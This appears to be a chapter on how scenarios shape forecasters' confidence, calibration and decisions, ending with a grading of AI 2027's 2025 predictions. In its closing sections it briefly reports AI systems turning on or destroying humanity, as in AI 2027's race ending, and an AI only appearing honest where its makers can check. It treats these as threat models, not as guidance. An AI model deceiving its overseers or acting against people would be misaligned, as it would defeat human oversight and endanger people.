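Schoemaker (1993) tested how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges, the intervals within which they expect a true value to fall. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that his participants were MBA students who made forecasts about strategic issues of their own choosing, such as a profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

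Schoemaker's explanation is that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, but they also judge detailed stories to be more likely than they are (the conjunction fallacy). A detailed story about an extreme outcome may therefore widen the range towards what it should have been. This is plausible, but the two errors may not be the same size. The study also had no control group, so it can't rule out that students would have widened their ranges just by thinking about the question for longer.

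In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 undergraduate psychology students read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none. The students then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made them more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read only one.

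These results look contradictory. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group or the students' familiarity with the subject might explain the difference. The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the width of a range, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main finding is about people's stated confidence, which they distinguished from subjective uncertainty. Subjective uncertainty did vary with the number and type of scenarios. Someone can admit that many outcomes are possible and still feel surer of their central forecast because the scenario gave them reasons for it.

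Phadnis and colleagues worked with transport experts instead of students. In one-day workshops at American transport agencies, executives, planners and others judged whether to make particular investments, such as highways and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered before seeing any scenario, again after working with one, and a third time after seeing them all. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed between the first and third answers, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814.

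People's recommendations can change even when their average confidence does not. At a state transport department, the experts' overall confidence was also statistically unchanged after they had seen all the scenarios, yet their "no" recommendations rose from 69 to 94 out of 343.

When experts worked with a single scenario, their judgements tended to shift to match it. At the port, 62 of the changed judgements were about investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of these (63%) became more favourable. Another 70 were about investments the group had found wasteful, and 48 of these (69%) became less favourable. There was no control group here either, and people who answer the same question twice will change some answers at random, but random changes wouldn't follow the assigned scenario. A more serious doubt is that the experts had just discussed and voted on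 the investments with their group, so some of the shift may have come from colleagues' influence or from a wish to be consistent with their own votes.

### Why imagining an outcome can make it seem likelier

Psychologists have long shared the worry about single scenarios. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People who had imagined a candidate's victory thought it more likely than people who had imagined his opponent's, though neither group had learned anything new about the election. Carroll proposed in 1978 that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

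Explaining an outcome can have a similar effect. A reader who works out why ministers would ignore complaints about an automated benefits system may never look for reasons why they wouldn't. In a 1991 review of such experiments, Derek Koehler argued that treating a hypothesis as true for the sake of a task is enough to increase people's confidence in it. Reading a scenario involves treating its events as true in the same way. Readers who become overconfident in a scenario about 2100 won't be able to check it against the result, as people who had overestimated Ford's chances could on election night.

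Tetlock found a version of this problem among political experts. He asked them about the future of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, and of the Japanese economy. They first gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes, then considered many more specific paths, which for Canada combined election results, the referendum, the state of the economy and how bitter the dispute became. Collins reports that the experts' probabilities for Canada added up to 1.0 before the exercise and to 1.58 on average afterwards, which is impossible because only one of the outcomes could happen.

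Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were usually better forecasters, but in the exercise their probabilities rose to a total of 2.09. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the experts most prone to the error were foxes who specialised in the country in question. Econlib also reports that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. It quotes Tetlock's explanation that once the stories become vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

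Experts can adjust their figures afterwards to add up to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily restore their accuracy. Suppose an expert first gives an 80% chance that Canada stays together and 20% that it breaks up. She then considers six different ways it could break up and gives each a 13% chance, because each seems possible once she has pictured it. Those six add up to 78%, which brings the total to 158%. If she scales everything down in proportion, the probability of a break-up becomes 78/158, or about 49%. Her figures are consistent again, but her estimate of a break-up has more than doubled without new evidence. If Canada stays together, her Brier score worsens from 0.08 to about 0.49. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs' even after this kind of adjustment.

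Some of the error probably came from having to give a number to every branch. Few people are comfortable using figures as small as 2% or 3%, and the excess grows with the number of branches. Someone who reads a story about Quebec might be less affected. Still, the test is useful for scenarios that may never resolve, because anyone can ask readers for probabilities before and after they read one and check whether the totals still make sense.

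### Three effects that "challenge" combines

Planners who say that a scenario challenged its readers could mean that the readers became less certain, changed their expectations, or became better calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a well-calibrated person gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of them will contain the true value.

A scenario can make readers both less certain and worse calibrated. Suppose a water company wants to know how much water people in ten similar towns will use next summer. The eventual figures, in litres per person per day, are 78, 84, 90, 95, 98, 102, 107, 112, 118 and 125. A forecaster gives one range for all ten towns and says it has an 80% chance of containing each town's figure.

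| Forecaster | Central estimate | 80% range | Towns inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too certain | 100 | 96–104 | 2 of 10 |
| Well calibrated | 100 | 80–120 | 8 of 10 |
| Wider range, same centre | 100 | 60–140 | 10 of 10 |
| Wider range, higher centre | 150 | 110–190 | 3 of 10 |

If the well-calibrated forecaster reads a vivid scenario about a heatwave and then gives the last range in the table, she has doubled the width of her range and changed her central belief. The scenario challenged her by either measure, but her range now contains only three of the ten towns instead of eight. If she had widened the range without moving its centre, it would have contained all ten, which is also poor calibration for an 80% forecast.

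The same scenario could help the forecaster who was too certain. If it persuaded him to widen his range from 96–104 to 80–120, the range would cover eight towns instead of two. So whether a scenario improves calibration depends on what its readers believed beforehand. Planners often assume, and often correctly, that their readers are overconfident, but a wider range after a workshop doesn't show that the readers needed to widen it.

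A change in central belief also needs to be judged on the evidence. Shell's managers were right to stop expecting smooth growth in oil demand, and the water forecaster was wrong to raise her estimate to 150. Even for a distant scenario, researchers can test its readers' calibration on other questions that resolve soon. This evidence would be indirect, since people who are well calibrated about next year may be poorly calibrated about the next century.

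### Do contrasting scenarios correct each other?

Scenario planners can reasonably object that experiments with a single story don't test what they recommend, which is to write several contrasting scenarios so that none dominates. If imagining a drought makes drought seem more likely, imagining a flood should make flood seem more likely too, and the reader should end up with a more balanced view.

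The evidence that contrasting scenarios make readers less confident is fairly weak. Kuhn and Sniezek found that a second, conflicting scenario did not reduce confidence. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence after several scenarios, although their experts became more willing to choose flexible investments. Tetlock's experts judged almost everything likelier after considering many contrasting futures.

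Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, tested pairs of opposing scenarios. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of demand figures for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast demand for the next week. One group saw only the figures. Two other groups also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant demand of 125 units, so they knew the best forecast was 125.

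Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. In all three groups, the students' answers implied that they expected demand to have a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, whether the true figure was 12.5 or 25.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand and discounted the other. If demand had just risen, the best case seemed to confirm a trend, although the rise was only random. The two opposing scenarios then reinforced an error instead of balancing it. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes another way scenarios can interfere with each other. In its two experiments, people's forecasts for a best or worst case depended on whether they had also seen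 the opposite case, even though a forecast for one future shouldn't depend on a description of another.

The accuracy result is a somewhat unfair test of scenarios. True demand was constant and the stories contained no useful information about it, so paying attention to them could only reduce accuracy. By contrast, a Shell manager in 1972 could learn from an analysis of Iran's reserves, and he was thinking years ahead. The finding on overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because both groups had read about extreme outcomes and still expected far too little variation.

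*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports better results from a large forecasting tournament. In its first year, the researchers randomly assigned participants to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. The probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

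People with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Among those working alone, the average Brier scores for forecasts in a question's first week were 0.41 with scenario training, 0.40 with probability training and 0.44 with neither. But in a question's last week, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams.

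This is good evidence that people can consider more futures without becoming less accurate. But the training also warned against the error that Tetlock's experts made, so we can't separate the benefit of the warning from the benefit of imagining more futures. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so participants could also revise their forecasts as news arrived.

Planners might object that all these experiments test the wrong thing, because planners don't want probabilities from anyone. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe the planners' view that there are too many possible futures for people to imagine them in terms other than plausibility. Leaving out the numbers would prevent a total of 158%, but it might only hide the problem. A minister who can fund either a reservoir or a flood barrier has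 to decide which danger is more pressing, and a vivid story can influence that judgement whether or not she writes down a percentage. Tetlock and Scoblic propose combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts, which would at least make such changes in judgement visible.

### Readers of AI scenarios

People disagree about AI partly because they find different stories convincing, so it would be useful to know how those stories affect them. The closest research is about debate. Specialists and skilled forecasters spent four months discussing long-run threats, including AI, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) comes from a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the risk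 AI poses to humanity in the next century.

Participants in such projects know they are in a dispute, and many have held their positions for years, whereas a member of the public who reads AI 2027 may have no firm opinion to defend. The transport workshops suggest that firmly held judgements change less often. At the port, experts who were certain of a judgement beforehand changed it 37% of the time after working with one scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues point out that part of this gap is an artefact, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. But if the pattern holds for AI, studies of committed specialists will underestimate how much a scenario affects everyone else.

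An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign people to read AI 2027, *AI as Normal Technology*, both or neither. Before and after, everyone would give probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as AI progress stalling, continuing with slow adoption, or continuing with fast adoption. Changes in those probabilities would show how each text affected its readers' expectations, and a total above 100% would reveal the error Tetlock found. The researchers would also ask for 80% ranges on things they could check within a year, such as how many companies use AI for a particular task. If readers of both texts gave wider ranges than readers of neither, but fewer of their ranges contained the true value, reading the pair would have made them both less certain and worse calibrated.

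## Would the scenario change a decision?

A scenario could give a minister well-calibrated beliefs about AI without changing what she does. Decision relevance is a scenario's ability to change someone's choice or justify keeping it. It is close to what Hulme and Dessai call decision success, but judging it doesn't require waiting to see how the decision turns out.

To judge whether a scenario would change a decision, we need to know who is deciding, what the options are, and when the decision is due. A scenario about automated benefits offices may matter a great deal to a minister who must sign a software contract in March, but not at all to a mayor who has no say in it. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a competition that the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, built around this point. Entrants received forecasts on five AI-related scenarios and a four-page template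 like the papers political leaders read. The organiser had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

### A choice between two policies

Suppose the minister has two options. Under policy A, her department automates as fast as it can. Under policy B, it automates more slowly and keeps enough officials to take the work back. The table gives invented values for how good or bad each result would be, counting everything she cares about.

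| Policy | Humans keep their influence | Humans lose their influence |
|---|---|---|
| A: automate quickly | 10 | −50 |
| B: keep enough officials | 6 | −10 |

Policy B costs her 4 points if nothing goes wrong and saves her 40 if something does. If $p$ is the chance that humans lose their influence, the expected values are

$$E(A)=10(1-p)-50p=10-60p$$

$$E(B)=6(1-p)-10p=6-16p$$

B is better than A when $6-16p>10-60p$, or when $p$ is above 4/44 (about 9%). At 5%, the expected value is 7 for A and 5.2 for B. At 20%, it is −2 for A and 2.8 for B.

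The minister therefore only needs to decide whether the chance is above or below 9%, not estimate it precisely. This partly answers the planners who refuse to give probabilities for scenarios. If she goes by expected value and chooses A, she is acting as if the chance were below 9%, even if she never states a number.

Now suppose she believes the chance is 20%, and a further scenario persuades her that it is 30%. B still leads, by 1.2 to −8, so the new scenario doesn't change her choice, however well researched it is. It would change her choice if she also had a policy C, which keeps AI out of her department altogether and is worth 2 if humans keep their influence and 0 if they lose it. At 20%, B beats C by 2.8 to 1.6, but at 30%, C beats B by 1.4 to 1.2.

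A scenario can also change the values in the table. Its author might explain that officials who rarely handle cases forget how, so they couldn't take the work back and B's −10 should be −40. At 20%, B is then worth −3.2 and A is worth −2, so the ranking reverses even though the minister's probability hasn't changed. Scenarios are probably most useful for this, since their authors describe what would happen rather than how likely it is.

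If she looks into the problem and finds that her officials would keep their skills by handling one case in ten, she keeps B. She now has a better reason for choosing it, because she has considered a scenario that could have changed her decision.

The calculation so far assumes that humans are equally likely to lose their influence under either policy. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have used forecasts too little, partly because they can't tell from a figure like 20% whether a particular course of action would change it. They recommend conditional questions, which ask how the future would differ under each option. Suppose the chance of losing influence is 8% under A and 3% under B. B is then slightly better, worth about 5.5 compared with 5.2 for A. Someone who used 8% for both policies would have chosen A.

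If one policy were best in every scenario, nobody would need probabilities. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* says it is more likely that a strategy will work in only some scenarios, so planners need to judge which scenarios are more likely. They can avoid this by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Choosing A could leave the minister 40 points worse off than choosing B, while choosing B could leave her at most 4 points worse off than choosing A, so this rule favours B. But it would favour B even if the chance of losing influence were one in a million.

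### Experiments on choices

Planners have stories about scenarios that changed a decision. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a scenario called "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market, convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. Experiments are much rarer. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, and the participants in all three were students. Two of them were the studies of confidence by Schoemaker and by Kuhn and Sniezek.

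In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. For example, a manager may approve a plan that saves 90 of 100 jobs but reject the same plan when told it cuts 10. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

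The framing result is useful for scenarios that may never resolve because, whatever happens later, a choice shouldn't depend on wording. But someone can be free of framing bias and still consistently choose the worse option. The result on decision quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues note, it came from the students' own reports. People who have just finished an elaborate exercise may well feel that they decided carefully even if they didn't.

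The experts in Phadnis and colleagues' transport workshops also changed many of their choices. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the new choices tended to be more flexible and more focused on long-term value. Flexible investments resemble policy B in the minister's table because they give up some benefit in good futures to limit damage in bad ones.

This is better evidence that scenarios can change decisions than that they improve them. The recommendations covered the next 30 years, so nobody could check whether they were right, and people answering questions in a workshop aren't committing to build a railway.

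A business simulation avoids the long wait because the researchers know which strategy will win. *Overcoming strategic persistence* used one in which players had to abandon a previously successful strategy to do well. Imagining several scenarios helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in the new strategy, although how much it helped depended on how they had been performing. But since switching was always right in this game, the experiment can't show whether scenarios would also persuade people to abandon a strategy they should keep.

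### Who the COVID-19 scenarios were for

The pandemic led organisations to publish many scenarios for readers with urgent decisions to make. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, evaluated 213 of them, mostly from the first half of 2020. They began with 262 candidates and used Spaniol and Rowland's definition to remove texts that weren't scenarios, but kept scenarios that weren't part of a set. Two raters independently classified each scenario by how it was made and what it contained, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

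| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Written entirely at arm's length from the organisations and people concerned | 77% of scenarios |
| Developed with decision-makers from the affected sector | 25 scenarios, from 5 publications |
| Written for general use rather than a particular sector or organisation | 65.7% of scenarios |
| Simple, such as a single paragraph or a list of bullet points | 83.1% of scenarios |
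| Revisited by the organisation that published them | Scenarios from 5 organisations |
| Accompanied by some implications for action | 16 publications |

Just over half of the scenarios involved some group work despite the lockdowns, but the collaborators were mainly colleagues and other scenario specialists rather than the people who would have to act.

The 25 exceptions had identifiable users. The Minnesota Department of Health developed three scenarios with education experts to prepare schools for the coming year, and listed requirements and recommendations for each. Other sets concerned American hospitals, a university, container shipping and the Glasgow region. Common words in these five sets included "patients", "staff" and "students". In the 48 scenarios from the Economist Intelligence Unit, the largest group from any publisher, common words included "countries", "global" and "economy".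 A head teacher deciding whether to reopen would get little from those scenarios, though an investor might get more.

The paper's figure of 7.5% for the share with implications for action comes from dividing 16 publications by 213 scenarios. Dividing by the total of 43 publications instead gives about 37%. That is still a minority, and some of the implications were vague, but it is much less damning.

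The sample may also make scenario writers look more detached than they were. Consultants have a reason to publish their scenarios, while a hospital that writes scenarios for its own managers may never release them. Crawford and Wright asked for unpublished scenarios and received some, but they couldn't know what they had missed.

Crawford and Wright had no way to assess what effect the scenarios had. They counted the involvement of decision-makers as a mark of quality because earlier research suggested that it leads to action. That assumption is reasonable, but they couldn't test it with the 213 scenarios. For example, a board may have ignored a scenario it helped write, and a mayor may have closed a market after reading a generic one.

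### Deciding when to reconsider

A scenario that is irrelevant to a choice today may become relevant in two years. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to name triggers, which are observable developments that would make them reassess a choice. A trigger is like a signpost tied to a particular decision. Their examples include AI systems showing that they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind scenarios of slow progress.

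The right trigger depends on the kind of policy. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody can buy the model yet. Help for workers can begin in response to measured effects such as lost jobs and falling wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that waits for mass unemployment before starting will leave people unprotected. A scenario in which jobs disappear quickly is therefore most relevant while there is still time to build these programmes, when the employment figures may look normal.

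Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances. These are good reasons not to commit to a policy years ahead, but officials can easily postpone a reassessment that commits them to nothing. The minister could commit to a procedure instead. If appeals against automated decisions fell by half, for example, her department would have a month to explain why and publish its reasons for keeping policy A.

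### Testing a policy with a scenario

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, asks anyone with an AI policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the scenario is doing what best serves their own interests. Planners usually work in the opposite order, starting with scenarios and then asking what to do about them.

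One proposal is to retrain workers whom AI replaces. In earlier technological changes, displaced workers could move to new kinds of work. But if AI can do all office work and researchers then use it to improve robots, the scenario's author has to say which jobs the retrained workers will do and how long those jobs will last. AI Futures Project thinks answering these questions will often reveal that the proposal depends on a bad analogy. It also describes finding a problem in an early version of one of its own scenarios, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before anyone had the technology to verify such an agreement. The group added a programme to develop that technology, and this changed its policy priorities as well as the story.

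The test can also expose proposals that consist only of appealing values, aims that nobody has thought through (such as "beating China"), and policies that don't address the main danger. It works best for comprehensive plans, because someone who proposes a small improvement can reasonably reply that it was never meant to solve everything.

AI Futures Project treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. An author can still pass by choosing favourable conditions. Passing would be harder if an opponent wrote the scenario, or if the policy had to work in several scenarios written by someone else. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios for this kind of use. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, departments should ask how they would meet their objectives in each. This gives officials a definite choice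 to examine, their own current plan, whereas most of the COVID-19 scenarios gave them none.

One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a scenario in which everyone pursues their interests would be misleading. AI Futures Project acknowledges that people don't always act in their own interests, but wants authors to explain any exceptions. It also acknowledges that writing a detailed story can make its author overconfident and too attached to one version of the future.

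### AI 2040

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario in support of a plan. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it is a normative scenario.

This scenario has a fairly definite decision-maker, an American president who would choose in 2028 or 2029 whether to adopt the plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. The plan's authors give a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. The scenario is still relevant despite this low figure, because a president deciding whether to adopt the plan needs to know what would follow if she did, not how likely she is to do so. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of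 total catastrophe even under the plan, and thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. These are the kind of conditional estimates that Sarma and colleagues ask for, though they come from one of the plan's authors and don't describe quite the same outcome.

Some of *Plan A*'s details would affect how a president designed the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips. *Plan A* calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan doesn't last much longer than that. Someone who thinks a government could hide a tenth of its chips would want a shorter agreement, or none.

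A more serious problem is that, as Alexander explains, the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave believably. It is reasonable to assume that the president chooses the plan, since the point is to see what happens if she does. But the plan runs until 2040, with at least two more presidential elections before then, and she can't choose what her successors will do. The scenario therefore probably makes the plan look better than it would be if she chose it.

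The scenario may also leave out options. A reader of the announcement complained that the American government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, although it has legal powers that might allow it to. If the reader is right, a president could compare the plan with every alternative its authors considered and still miss one that her advisers would raise immediately.

### When a scenario serves its sponsor

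A company that sells administrative software could commission a scenario in which every country that keeps its human officials falls behind. If ministers read it and sign contracts, the scenario has changed a decision to the company's benefit, even if it is false. It would therefore rate highly if we judged scenarios only by whether they change decisions.

Scenario writers have interests of their own. Crawford and Wright suggest that consultancies may have published COVID-19 scenarios to attract clients, and some of the publications advertised help working out the implications. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, says many supporters of unconstrained AI development tell an optimistic story in which AGI opens up new solutions to political problems. That story would suit a company that wants less regulation, just as AI 2040 suits a group that wants governments to adopt its plan.

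Waiting for the outcome wouldn't necessarily expose the bias, because people who believe a scenario may help bring it about. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

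A sponsor who wanted the minister to choose policy B could change the competing policy's −50 to −500, which would lower the threshold from 9% to about 0.8%. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending this way. The other criteria offer some protection against inflated figures. Causal transparency, for example, requires the sponsor to show how the damage would come about, so the minister can ask why it is ten times worse than she thought.

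A sponsor could also leave out policy C, or any future in which cautious countries do well. A reader can check for such omissions by asking which scenario a rival sponsor would have paid for. A vivid story might also raise the minister's probability from 5% to 15% without giving her any new evidence. Her advisers can detect this by asking for her estimate before and after she reads it. Checking for consistency gives less protection, because a rich sponsor can pay an editor to remove the contradictions.

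None of these checks will detect invented data, so someone independent also has to examine the sources. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI that OpenAI funded. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's results.

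A sponsor's interest doesn't show that a scenario is wrong. Shell paid for Wack's scenarios and hoped to profit from them. It would have lost money by acting on false ones, so it had good reason to want them accurate. The software company has no such reason, because it keeps its fee even if the ministers regret their contracts.

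## What can be learned when part of a scenario comes true or fails?

Most long scenarios include claims about the next few years, which anyone can check before the final outcome is known. Checking them is called partial resolution, and it lets ministers who sign a contract because of a scenario learn something about it before its last year. Few organisations attempt this (only five revisited the COVID-19 scenarios they had published), and those that do still have to decide how much one fulfilled or failed prediction should change their view of the rest of the scenario.

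### How much one observation should count

A signpost is an observation that someone names in advance as evidence that one scenario rather than another is unfolding. Suppose a hydrologist thinks there is a 20% chance that her city will enter a ten-year drought and an 80% chance that rainfall will vary as it always has. She considers two signposts for the coming year.

She gives the city's reservoirs a 0.9 probability of being half empty by September in a long drought and 0.75 under the rival, because they are half empty in most Septembers anyway. She gives a spring that has flowed for a century a 0.6 probability of drying up in a long drought, but only 0.1 under the rival.

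The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is under one scenario, divided by how probable it is under the other. It is 1.2 for the reservoirs and 6 for the spring. To find out what she should believe afterwards, she multiplies her odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

where $S$ is the scenario, $R$ the rival and $E$ the observation. Her odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Half-empty reservoirs raise them to 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or 23%. A dry spring raises them to 1.5, or 60%.

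| Signpost | Under the scenario | Under the rival | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoirs half empty | 0.9 | 0.75 | 23% | 9% |
| Old spring dries up | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 10% |

If the reservoirs are half empty, the drought scenario predicted correctly, but the hydrologist has learned almost nothing because the rival scenario predicted the same thing. She would learn much more if the prediction failed. Authors who list their successes without checking whether rival scenarios also predicted them can therefore make a very weak record look strong.

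These results depend on her judgement. If such springs dry up in three ordinary years out of ten, the ratio for the spring falls from 6 to 2, and her belief rises only to 33%. She has also assumed there are only two possibilities, but a new quarry might have drained the spring. And she can't give a low river full weight as further evidence, since the same dry summer would lower both the river and the reservoirs.

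### AI 2027 and its first grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made an unusual effort in *AI 2027* to write a scenario that people could check. They describe their goal as predictive accuracy, and they filled the early part of the story with figures. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research until they far surpass people in 2027. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and AI destroys humanity in the race ending.

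*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared those figures with what had happened. Its method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving along it and shifts the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match. A pace multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

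| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | More like 0–2 months |

They estimated that the quantitative measures, in aggregate, were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In a note added to the post, they reported that more data had come in by July 2026 and that a preliminary analysis put the figure at about 75%.

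The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, about 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their own 65% estimate about a year later, to mid-2030.

The 65% also depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead, because they consider computing power less central than what AI systems can do with it, and got between 58% and 66%. That's a reasonable choice, and it lowered their scenario's score. But they could have prevented any doubt about it by publishing the weights along with the scenario.

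Another item has two possible grades. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph originally published. That graph contained an error, but it was the prediction readers saw in April 2025, so a strict grader would probably use 0.66.

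On the programming test, at least, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the prediction less generously than an outside check did, even though they are two of the scenario's five authors. The outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, credits Anthropic's Opus 4.1 with 80% in August 2025 and its next model with 82% in September, and calls the prediction "remarkably close". Lifland and Kokotajlo gave 74.5% for Opus 4.1 and called progress surprisingly slow. The higher figures probably come from letting a model make several attempts and choose between them. Both are real scores, but nobody had specified beforehand which would count.

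The hardest item to grade was "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the scenario's starting estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. One of the scenario's authors, replying on Second Thoughts, a newsletter whose writer had questioned the grading, said the item's low grade of 17% mostly reflected this revision of the starting level. Progress during the year may still have been considerable. A grade can therefore be low because progress was slow or because the forecaster misjudged the starting point, and the 65% combines both effects.

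### Which ending do the grades favour?

Readers can learn little from this about whether humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and then the more hopeful one, "starting from roughly the same premises". Both endings share the part of the story that covers revenue, test scores and computing power in 2025. Each observation therefore has the same probability under both endings, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whether the prediction succeeded or failed.

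The same items do distinguish fast progress from slow progress. Someone who doubted that AI would improve quickly had reason to take the scenario's early chapters more seriously when OpenAI's revenue passed $18 billion, and less seriously when the programming scores fell short. But the multiplier can't test whether events are following the scenario's path, because Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate it only after judging that events are roughly following it.

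A few of the qualitative predictions bear more directly on the endings. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that the leading companies were closer together than expected. A company with rivals right behind it has more to lose by slowing down, so this miss may slightly favour the race ending. The scenario also predicted that, in ordinary use, chatbots would no longer misbehave as strikingly as in 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them to. The paper accepts one potential counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it.

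Nobody could grade the most important question about OpenBrain's AI, which is whether it is robustly committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about what its makers can check. One reader of the grading post complained that revenue and test scores get rigorous grades, while claims about alignment (whether an AI system's aims match its makers' intentions) can't be graded "until something goes properly wrong".

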